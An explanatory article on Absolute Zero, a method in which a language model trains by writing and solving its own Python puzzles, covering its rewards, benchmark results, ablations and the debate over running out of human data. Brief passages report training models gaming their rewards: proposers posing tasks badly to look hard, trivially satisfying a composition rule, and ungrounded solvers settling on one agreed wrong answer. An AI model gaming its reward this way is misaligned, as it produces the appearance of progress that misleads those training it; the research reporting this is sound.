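# Absolute Zero: training a reasoning model on problems it sets itself, and the debate over running out of human data

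## What is Absolute Zero, and how does a model train on problems it sets itself?

Absolute Zero is a proposed way to train language models to reason without giving them any practice problems. One model writes its own problems and tries to solve them, a computer program checks the answers, and the model learns from both writing and solving. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed the approach in *Absolute Zero* in May 2025, along with a working system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which trains on small puzzles about Python programs. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University, published the work later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

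### Background

Training of this kind starts from a base model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of mostly human writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model behind its R1 system on web pages and e-books, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. A base model can often produce something that looks like a solution to a maths problem, but it is unreliable. Developers can improve it through imitation, training it to reproduce step-by-step solutions written by people or stronger models, but good solutions are slow and expensive to produce.

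Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require example responses for the model to imitate. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known correct one or runs it against tests, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, with no imitation beforehand, to produce R1-Zero. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and the required format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek went back to collecting thousands of example responses for the finished R1. Researchers call R1-Zero's approach the zero setting.

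In the zero setting, people still choose the questions and supply the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues compared AZR with zero-setting models that had each trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 problems. They wanted to remove this dependence on people too, partly because good human-written problems may run short and partly because a model more capable than people might learn little from problems people can set.

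The idea of a learner that sets its own exercises is older than language models. Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes a system that keeps searching for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve. It followed his earlier work in which one agent invents questions for another. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. In asymmetric self-play (2018), one copy of an agent sets tasks for another copy. AZR applies the same idea to a language model that reasons at length, and uses a Python interpreter to check the model's work.

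### The training objective

The model plays two roles. As the proposer it writes a task, and as the solver it answers one. Both roles use the same network with the same weights, written θ, and only the prompt differs. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,\tau,\,x,\,y^\star,\,y}\big[R_{\text{propose}}(\tau,\theta)+\lambda\,R_{\text{solve}}(y,y^\star)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over many rounds of proposing and solving. In each round, the proposer receives context z, which in AZR consists of past tasks, and writes a proposal τ. The environment, here the Python interpreter, turns the proposal into a question x with a correct answer y*. The solver writes an answer y. The model receives a reward for the quality of the proposal plus a reward for the correctness of the answer, and λ sets the balance between them.

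In ordinary RLVR, the questions and their correct answers come from a fixed collection, and the only reward is the solver's. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) describes AZR as RLVR on whatever mix of tasks the proposer produces. That mix can shift during training because the proposer's reward depends on the current solver. A puzzle that earned a high reward at step 50 may earn nothing at step 300, once the solver always gets it right.

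### Three tasks from one program

AZR builds its tasks from triplets. A triplet consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. By hiding different parts of it, AZR obtains three types of task. The following program, a shortened version of one that AZR worked on in training, finds the pairs of numbers in a list that multiply to a given target:

```python
def f(numbers, target):
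    return [(a, b)
            for i, a in enumerate(numbers)
            for b in numbers[i + 1:]
            if a * b == target]
```

With the input `[2, 3, 5, 7, 10], 10` it returns `[(2, 5)]`.

In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. It must trace the loops without running the code, checking 2 × 3, then 2 × 5, and so on. Python then compares the prediction with the actual output.

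In an abduction task, the solver instead sees the program and the output `[(2, 5)]` and has to find an input that produces it. Many inputs do, so AZR runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any that gives the right output. For example, `[2, 5], 10` would pass, but `[5, 2], 10` would fail because the program would return the pair in the opposite order. Zhao and colleagues observed a good deal of trial and error on these tasks. In one of their examples, the model tries several inputs that don't work before finding one that does, and it differs from the proposer's input.

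In an induction task, the solver has to write the missing program from a short message describing it and some inputs with their outputs. The proposer supplies ten inputs; the solver sees half of them, and AZR tests the solver's program on the rest. This helps catch programs that fit only the visible examples. A program that stopped at the first matching pair would handle `[2, 3, 5, 7, 10], 10` correctly but fail on `[1, 2, 3, 6], 6`, where the right output is `[(1, 6), (2, 3)]`. A program that listed the visible answers in a chain of if-statements would fail on nearly all the hidden inputs. The solver gets a message as well as examples because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs. AZR does not check the message's content, so an unhelpful message can make a task much harder.

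### One training step

AZR keeps past tasks in buffers, one for each task type, and must fill them before training begins. Zhao and colleagues gave it a single starting triplet, built on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. With its weights fixed, the base model wrote more programs, using first that triplet and then its own earlier programs as examples, until it had 256 valid triplets. Zhao and colleagues say the base model could have started without any example, and that they included one partly to show that a user can choose the starting material.

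AZR then begins each training step by drawing from the buffers. For a new deduction or abduction task, it picks six past triplets at random, shows them to the proposer, and tells it to write something different. The proposer writes a program and one input. For a new induction task, AZR picks one existing program, and the proposer writes the ten inputs and the message.

The proposer doesn't have to write the output, because Python computes it by running the program. The answer key is therefore correct even when the model couldn't have worked out the answer itself. This lets the model set itself problems it can't yet solve.

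Before a proposal becomes a task it has to pass three checks:

1. The program must run on the given input without an error and return something.
2. It must not use any module on a forbidden list. Some of the entries, such as `subprocess`, could let a program interfere with the machine. Others, such as `random` and `datetime`, would make its output depend on chance or on the clock. The list also contains `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, whose functions scramble an input so thoroughly that working back from the output is practically impossible.
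3. It must give the same output when AZR runs it a second time. If the output changed from run to run, there would be no fixed answer to compare with. Two matching runs do not prove that a program is deterministic, but Zhao and colleagues settled on two to save computing time.

These checks establish only that a puzzle has a definite answer, not that it is a good puzzle. Some programs contained variables that gave the answer away. Zhao and colleagues tried deleting such variables automatically, found that performance fell, and left them in. Deleting comments from the programs also lowered performance. They attribute this to comments acting as hints from the proposer to the solver, which make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

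Every valid task enters its buffer, whether or not the proposer earns a reward for it. If the proposer produces too few valid tasks to fill the batch, AZR adds old ones. The solver then attempts the batch with one part of each task hidden, and Python checks its answers. To score the proposals, AZR estimates how hard each new task is by having the current model attempt it eight times. After scoring both roles, AZR updates the shared weights.

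Much of the time in each training step is spent measuring difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026), which introduces a later self-play method, reran AZR's loop for comparison, using a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. A step took 163 seconds on average, including 72 seconds to score the proposals, mostly through the repeated attempts, and 14 seconds to update the weights.

### What each role earns

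The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward, the learnability reward, depends on the share s of the eight attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the solver gets a task right in two of eight attempts, s = 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is 0.875 for one success and 0.125 for seven. It is 0 if the solver fails every attempt or succeeds in all eight. The reasoning is that the solver learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, since all its attempts receive the same score.

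Training also penalizes bad responses. A response in the right format but with a wrong answer scores −0.5, and one that breaks the format scores −1. The format penalties can dominate early training with a weak model. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, describes a five-day student replication that used a 3-billion-parameter model and a narrow family of number-theory problems. The proposer's reward stayed negative until around step 180 of 200, when the model learned to format its proposals properly. The formula gives never-solved and always-solved tasks a reward of 0, but *CompassPlay* describes a fixed penalty for them in AZR's loop.

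Among tasks that the solver gets right at least once, the learnability reward rises steadily as the success rate falls, so the highest reward goes to a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. Zhao and colleagues, however, explain the reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

The small number of attempts softens this. Suppose the solver's true chance of success on a task is p. Averaged over many rounds of eight attempts, 1 − s equals 1 − p. But with probability (1 − p)⁸ all eight attempts fail, and the proposer then receives 0 where 1 − s would have given it 1. The expected reward is therefore

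$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}]=(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

which peaks at about 0.65 when p is roughly 0.26. A task with a true success chance of one in eight has an expected reward of only 0.53, because about a third of the time nobody would see it solved. A task with an even chance has 0.50. So the proposer does best, on average, with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which is hard but not extreme. The figure depends on the number of attempts, though. With 64 attempts per task the peak would move down to about 6%, and a fixed penalty for unsolved tasks would push it up somewhat.

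Chae and colleagues gave AZR a reward that peaks at medium difficulty, expecting such tasks to give the strongest training signal. The reward, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, is 1 when the success rate s is one half and 0 when s is 0 or 1. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and they concluded that the shape of the reward matters less than other parts of the system. The result is less surprising given that AZR's own reward, in expectation, already favours tasks with a success rate of a quarter over near-impossible ones.

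A proposer rewarded for medium-difficulty tasks can make a task look hard by posing it badly, as *Skill Self-Play* (2026) points out. That system withholds the reward from tasks that fail a separate quality check. AZR is partly protected because every valid triplet contains at least one correct answer. The protection is weaker for induction, where a vague message can leave the solver guessing.

*CompassPlay* raises a different objection: a reward based only on success rate treats two tasks with the same rate alike, even if they exercise quite different skills. Its alternative rewards a task when learning from it would move the solver's weights in the same direction as learning from a small reference set of problems. In coding self-play, this reward led to higher average accuracy than AZR's, by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. However, the reference set consisted of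 32 mathematics problems with solutions from an existing collection, so the method again relied on outside problems.

Zhao and colleagues tried adding to the reward, including bonuses for complicated programs and for programs unlike the examples in the prompt, but saw no significant difference. The simple reward seems to have been enough to make the tasks harder over time. When Chae and colleagues sampled 800 deduction tasks from different points in a training run and had models attempt each one eight times, the later tasks proved harder. The proposer and solver partly compete, since the solver's rewards often fall when the proposer's rise, but the proposer gets no reward for a task the solver never solves.

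### Updating the model

Whether a reward is high or low depends on what is typical for that kind of response. Reinforcement learning methods therefore subtract a baseline, usually an average reward, from each reward. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. The choice of average matters in AZR because one batch mixes two roles and three task types, and their typical rewards differ widely.

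Suppose that induction proposals currently average 0.2 and that all responses in the batch together average 0.45. An induction proposal that earns 0.4 is a good one of its kind. Measured against the overall average it would count as a poor one, and training would push the model away from it. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with a method they call Task-Relative REINFORCE++, which keeps six separate averages, one for each pairing of role and task type:

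$$A_{\text{task,role}}=\frac{r-\mu_{\text{task,role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task,role}}}$$

Here μ is the average reward for that pairing in the current batch, and σ is its standard deviation. Subtracting μ removes the part of the reward that depends only on the kind of task, which would otherwise add noise to every update. Dividing by σ puts the rewards for all six pairings on the same scale.

The method falls between two existing ones. REINFORCE++, from which it takes its name, uses a single average for the whole batch. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, has the model answer each question several times and compares those answers with one another. This gives a more exact baseline but requires several training answers per question, and AZR draws only one. AZR also makes eight attempts at each new task, but it uses them to score the proposer.

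AZR updates the model using the clipped objective of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Clipping limits how far a single step can shift the model's probabilities. Unlike many training recipes, AZR has no penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for all their runs. Training lasted 500 steps, with a batch of 64 responses for each of the six pairings, or 384 per step. The main experiments started from two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. One was the general base model, and the other had extra training on code. According to Wingard, training a model of this size takes about 60 hours on four A800 GPUs.

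## How much did the model improve, and what caused the improvement?

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on problems unlike the puzzles it had trained on. Three benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, test whether a model can write programs that meet a written description. Six others consist of mathematics problems, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Each model answered each question once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text, so the answer doesn't vary from run to run. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

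Besides the two 7-billion-parameter (7B) models, Zhao and colleagues trained three more Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All were small even by the standards of early 2025, and their scores can't be used to judge what current systems can do.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
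| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (general) | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

For the general 14B model Zhao and colleagues give only the nine separate benchmark scores, and the averages in its row follow from those.

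Every model improved, and by more in mathematics than in coding, although AZR trains only on Python puzzles. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models that other groups had trained by RLVR on human-written coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. This average exaggerates the contrast, because four of the six started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, which were already good at mathematics and had less to gain. The other two, both versions of AceCoder, started from the same coder model as AZR and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. AZR gained 15.2 points, still more than three times as much as either.

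Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to format answers correctly. Before training, Llama scored 31.7 on HumanEval+ but 0 on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that the LiveCodeBench grader could not parse its answers. Its rise from 0 to 8.5 there accounts for nearly half of its overall gain. In the student replication by Wingard and two teammates, accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points, but badly formatted responses kept the solver's accuracy low throughout.

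Zhao and colleagues also report that larger models gain more, based on the three coder models. That trend comes entirely from mathematics, since in coding the 14B model gained no more than the 3B model. The 14B coder model also had unusual room to improve, because it started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model. It got none of the 60 AIME questions right before training and 13 afterwards. Among the general models, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the gain only from 7.0 to 8.0. Benchmarks that resemble AZR's own deduction and abduction tasks provide better evidence that size matters. On those, the 7B and 14B models kept improving after step 200, while the 3B model levelled off.

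Some scores on individual benchmarks fell, which the averages don't show. The general 14B model fell from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, a drop of 12 of the benchmark's 164 problems, but gained 13.5 points on LiveCodeBench. The general 7B model lost 1.9 points on HumanEval+, and Llama lost 2.9 on MBPP+.

The benchmark averages give a lot of weight to a few questions. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. AZR-Coder-7B, the version trained from the 7B coder model, answered six more AIME questions correctly than its starting model, four from 2024 and two from 2025. Those six answers account for 3.3 points of its 15.2-point gain in average mathematics score. Zhao and colleagues give no error bars, but treating each benchmark's questions as a random sample gives AZR-Coder-7B's overall score a standard error of about 1.2 points. Its 10.2-point overall gain is far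 too large to be due to chance, though chance could easily explain a difference of one or two points between two models.

### The comparison with models trained on human problems

AZR-Coder-7B had the highest overall score of the 7B models compared. It scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 math and science problems, but the two started from different models. The next table groups the main results by starting model, using the scores on Zhao and colleagues' project page.

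| Starting model | System | Human problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | AZR | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | AZR | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

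Overall, AZR finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero when trained from the general model, while AZR-Coder-7B, trained from the coder model, finished 1.8 points ahead. AZR-Coder-7B leads Open-Reasoner-Zero by 6.0 points in coding but trails it by 2.5 in mathematics. Most of the coding lead existed before any reinforcement learning, because the coder model started 4.6 points above the general one in coding.

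AZR clearly beat AceCoder-Rule, which started from the same coder model, but AceCoder-Rule had trained only on coding problems, and most of AZR's lead was in mathematics. AZR led by 1.6 points in coding. The most direct test of the main claim would be to train the coder model on Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

Specialist mathematics models also beat AZR-Coder-7B at mathematics. Oat-Zero scored 44.3 and PRIME-Zero 45.8, against 39.1 for AZR-Coder-7B, though both were much weaker at coding. Oat-Zero had the advantage of starting from a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training. PRIME-Zero may have had the same advantage, but Zhao and colleagues list it under the coder model in their main results and under the mathematics model in their appendix. In coding, AZR-Coder-7B led the best coding specialist by only 0.3 points. On Llama, training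 on SimpleRL-Zoo's human-written problems produced a gain of 4.5 points, against 3.2 for AZR.

In the comparisons from a shared starting model, AZR did about as well as models trained on several thousand human problems, which is a considerable result for a system that used none. The comparisons therefore don't show that self-made problems are better than human ones. Starting from the general 7B model, AZR also matched Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which scored 46.7. According to Zhao and colleagues, Alibaba used a million example responses and 150,000 reinforcement-learning pairs to make that version.

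### Which parts of the system mattered

The full system raised the general 7B model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. To find out what caused the gain, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and retrained the model.

In one variant, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver. The model still wrote tasks but got no reward or training for writing them. It scored 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full method. Learning to set good tasks, the most distinctive part of the proposal, therefore accounts for about a fifth of the improvement, and the 1.4-point difference is small enough to be partly chance. The tasks in this variant could still change during training, because both roles share one network and the proposer changed as the solver learned. The researchers concede that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of the system for now,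 and suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other during training.

Showing the proposer past tasks made more difference. Replacing the six changing examples with a fixed prompt lowered the score to 43.8, with nearly all of the loss in mathematics. The examples are meant to make the proposer write something new each time, so the score probably fell because the tasks became less varied.

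Removing induction also gave an overall average of 43.8. Training on deduction alone, in which the model predicts what a program returns, gave 43.3 and still produced half of the total gain. Most of the loss was again in mathematics, where the average fell from 38.4 to 32.0 with deduction alone. The coding average stayed between 54.2 and 55.2 in every variant.

Chae and colleagues conclude from their own study of AZR that the proposer is the critical component, because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult questions. The ablations support part of this conclusion, showing that varied tasks matter a good deal but that rewarding the model for writing them adds less.

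Zhao and colleagues tried several changes that they expected to help but that did not, and they describe the results without giving scores. In one experiment, they filled the starting buffer with programs from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, instead of programs the base model had written. Coding scores started higher but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower. They think this hints that a model learns mathematics better from material it produced itself.

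Performance dropped when Zhao and colleagues deleted variables that revealed the answer. They think the proposer may have learned less because it was rewarded for programs that no longer matched what it had written. They also think a solver can benefit from reasoning its way to an answer it can already see.

Zhao and colleagues then tried requiring the proposer, about half the time, to write a program that used one to three earlier programs. The new program often just returned an earlier program's result unchanged, which met the requirement without making the task harder. They also tried a fourth task type, predicting which error a faulty program would raise, but it took extra computing time and made no noticeable difference.

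### Did training create new ability?

A model that answers more questions correctly on the first try may have learned to solve problems that were previously beyond it. Or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In practice they draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and estimate

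$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes those rates to 90% and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

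*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in RLVR generally. The paper appeared a month before AZR, and Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang co-wrote both. It compares RLVR-trained models with their starting models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark also used to evaluate AZR, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

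With that many attempts, a model might reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest school-level word problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved 25 of these, with at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are unlikely in coding, where an answer must pass a set of tests. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonably high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Training on a stronger model's responses, by contrast, let models solve problems they previously could not.

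Zhao and colleagues tested AZR with only one answer per problem. In October 2025, Chae and colleagues ran AZR's code on the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 coder models and measured pass@k on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. AZR scored higher with few attempts and the base models scored higher with many, but the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant. The study found no sign that AZR could solve problems the base models couldn't, and no clear sign that it had lost the ability to solve any. Chae and colleagues infer that AZR preserves the range of problems the base model can solve better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because its tasks are more varied. They tested only AZR and its base models, so the comparison with RLVR depends on results from other studies.

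The model's output became less varied during training, as happens in RLVR. In the 3B model, variety fell faster when the proposer was trained as well as the solver. This fits the view that AZR mostly raises the probability of solutions the model was already likely to produce.

Chae and colleagues also argue that AZR cannot escape its base model even in principle. They adapt an argument about RLVR from another group, which describes each update as

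$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

Here π_t(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to question x after t updates. The weight w_t is larger for better-rewarded responses, and Z_t rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying a probability of zero by a weight leaves it at zero, so the trained model can never give a response that the base model had no chance of giving.

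The argument is valid, but the pass@k measurements are better evidence. It proves less than it seems to because language models give almost every possible text some probability, however tiny. Chae and colleagues extend it to tiny probabilities by showing that a single update can multiply the total probability of very unlikely responses by no more than some constant, and conclude that this total stays negligible. But the limit compounds with each update. If the constant were 1.05, the limit after AZR's 500 steps would be about 40 billion times the starting value. The formula also treats each question separately, while a real update changes weights that affect the model's answers to every question. AZR never trained on an AIME problem, so its AIME scores could rise only through these indirect effects.

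How much those measurements matter depends partly on what "ability" means. A base model that finds a solution once in 200 attempts is useful to a programmer who can run all 200 against a set of tests. It is of little use to someone who needs one answer and cannot check it, and for that person AZR's gain is real whether training added new solutions or only made existing ones more likely. That distinction matters a great deal, however, to the hope that self-play will take models well beyond what they learned from human text.

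Another doubt is that five of the six models Zhao and colleagues trained are Qwen models. Wingard points to *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, which found that Qwen models can improve under RLVR even when the rewards give no useful information about correctness. If so, a rising score on a Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from its training tasks. Training AZR with random rewards would test this directly, but Zhao and colleagues report no such run. The ablations are some reassurance, because removing task types or past examples lowered scores by about 3 points, and the choice of tasks would hardly matter if any reward worked. Llama, the only model from outside the Qwen family, improved the least.

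Yue and colleagues do not regard the limit as permanent, and they call for longer training, better exploration and tasks that involve many rounds of interaction. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can already take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks. AZR produces its own progression, since its tasks get harder as the solver improves, but this did not raise the limit in the two small models that Chae and colleagues tested.

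## Does Absolute Zero get around the shortage of human data?

The "data wall" is the claim that AI progress will slow because useful human-written data is running out. The phrase covers two shortages. To pretrain a base model, developers need enormous amounts of reasonably well-written text on almost any subject. For reinforcement learning, they need much less data, but it must consist of good problems whose answers a program can check. Absolute Zero is directly relevant only to the shortage of problems.

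### The supply of text

In the best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a short piece of text, about 0.8 of an English word on average. If trends continued, they expected developers to be training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Developers can cut running costs by training smaller models on more text, and if they did this aggressively enough, they could have used up the stock by 2025.

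In 2022, the group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The researchers later moved that date to 2028 because they found that carefully filtered web pages worked better than collections of books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text several times without much loss. The size of the stock therefore depends on technique as well as on how much people have written, and the later dates could move again.

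In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end". He said computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet" (RNZ, 2024). He suggested that AI systems could generate new data themselves. Villalobos and colleagues also thought progress after 2030 would need new methods, such as synthetic data or more efficient learning, and expected these to succeed.

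The forecast period has now begun, and 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still gave Epoch AI's range in October 2026. In *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 and 段 argue that the shortage is more of usable text than of text in total. They estimate that online text grows by less than 10% a year, while the amount leading models need multiplies with each generation. Owners also now charge for content that developers used to take freely. Google, for example, pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Some languages have much less text available. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

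Others doubt that a lack of text slowed pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives their two main arguments: data centres take time to build, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance, such as reinforcement learning. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training done after pretraining. Progress of that kind requires new problems but little new text.

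### The supply of problems

Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build reinforcement learning environments, software in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. It concluded that creating tasks and environments had become "a key bottleneck". Without enough variety in them, labs risk wasting much of the computing power they use for this training.

With AZR, labs can produce tasks without paying anyone to write them. However, its tasks are all short, self-contained Python puzzles, while labs have moved well beyond the maths and coding problems they started with.

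The number of problems may also matter less than AZR's comparison with other models suggests. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning on one human example almost matched training on thousands, and another in which puzzles generated by a human-designed procedure improved mathematical reasoning. If one problem can do nearly as well as thousands, then AZR matching models trained on several thousand human problems, while using none itself, is weaker evidence that self-made tasks can relieve a real shortage.

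### What people still supplied

AZR used no human-written practice problems, but people supplied a good deal else:

- The base models had learned English, Python and mathematics from mostly human-written text.
- The Python interpreter, which people designed and wrote, computes the correct answers.
- Zhao and colleagues chose the three task types, and the model cannot add a fourth.
- They also wrote the prompts. The one for induction tasks describes the exercise as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject". It asks for inputs that cover the program's whole range and differ from one another, and for a challenge that is hard but not impossible.
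- They set the filters and the reward formulas.

The prompt already describes in plain English what makes a good problem, even though the model is supposed to learn this from the learnability reward.

On one view, the phrase "zero data" is misleading, because a model that had never read human text could not write a Python program. The reply is that the phrase refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. Zhao and colleagues state this most precisely in their discussion of earlier work, where they write that "no external prompt data or answers are provided to the learner". AZR and the models they compare it with all started from pretrained networks, but the others were then trained on human problems too, so the label marks a real difference.

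In the preprint's abstract, the model improves "without relying on any external data". The NeurIPS version changed this to "without relying on any external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on the output of another model. The new phrase is more precise because it allows for the interpreter's feedback, which comes from outside the model but not from a person. However, the NeurIPS abstract kept the claim that AZR trained "entirely without external data", and the title still ends in "Zero Data".

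The reply settles what the label means, but pretraining still affects which tasks a model can invent. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 queries each without any examples. The collections differed markedly, which suggests that each model's pretraining influenced what it wrote. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 11.1. Prompting with an existing pool of 175 instructions raised the score to as much as 29.1. These were general queries, not Python puzzles, but the results suggest that a model produces less varied tasks on its own than when it starts from outside material.

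### Can the loop run indefinitely?

Zhao and colleagues write that the cycle of proposing and solving tasks "can be repeated indefinitely". But training has often collapsed in other self-play systems. Their tasks became repetitive, trivial or invalid, and the models stopped improving or got worse.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what keeps such a loop stable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AZR's deduction task, which is to predict what a Python program returns. They then repeated the experiment in a small made-up language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. This removed complications such as the model's prior knowledge of Python and outputs that vary from run to run.

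The first of three things they varied was the filter. In Python, it was much like AZR's and required a program to run and give a repeatable output. With the filter off, any proposal in a readable format entered training.

The second was the solver's reward. A grounded solver earned its reward by matching the interpreter's output. An ungrounded solver wrote 16 answers to each task, and each answer earned the share of the 16 that agreed with it:

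$$r(a_i)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a_i]$$

If 12 answers agree, each of them earns 0.75, even if all 12 are wrong.

The third was the proposer's reward, which was higher when the solver failed more often. For a grounded proposer, the solver counted as failing when its answer didn't match the interpreter's output, and for an ungrounded proposer, when it didn't match the answer the proposer had claimed.

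The table gives the accuracy of all seven configurations. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Filter | Proposer | Solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
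| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the solver learned in every run that used the filter, but its performance fell to almost nothing in every run that didn't. The ungrounded solvers failed because they were rewarded for agreement, which is easier to achieve than correctness. Within about 200 steps, they were giving the same wrong answer every time, which earned full reward and left nothing to learn from. The grounded solvers failed because the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python lists a set, so the solver learned nothing from the "correct" answers.

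Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without the filter, but their results support this only for Python. In the small language, where no expression can have an ambiguous output, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting level. The gains there are also uncertain because each score comes from 150 test items and has a standard error of about 4 points, which makes 0.58 without the filter hard to tell apart from 0.60 with it. Pu and colleagues call the collapse irreversible but describe no run in which they turned the filter back on.

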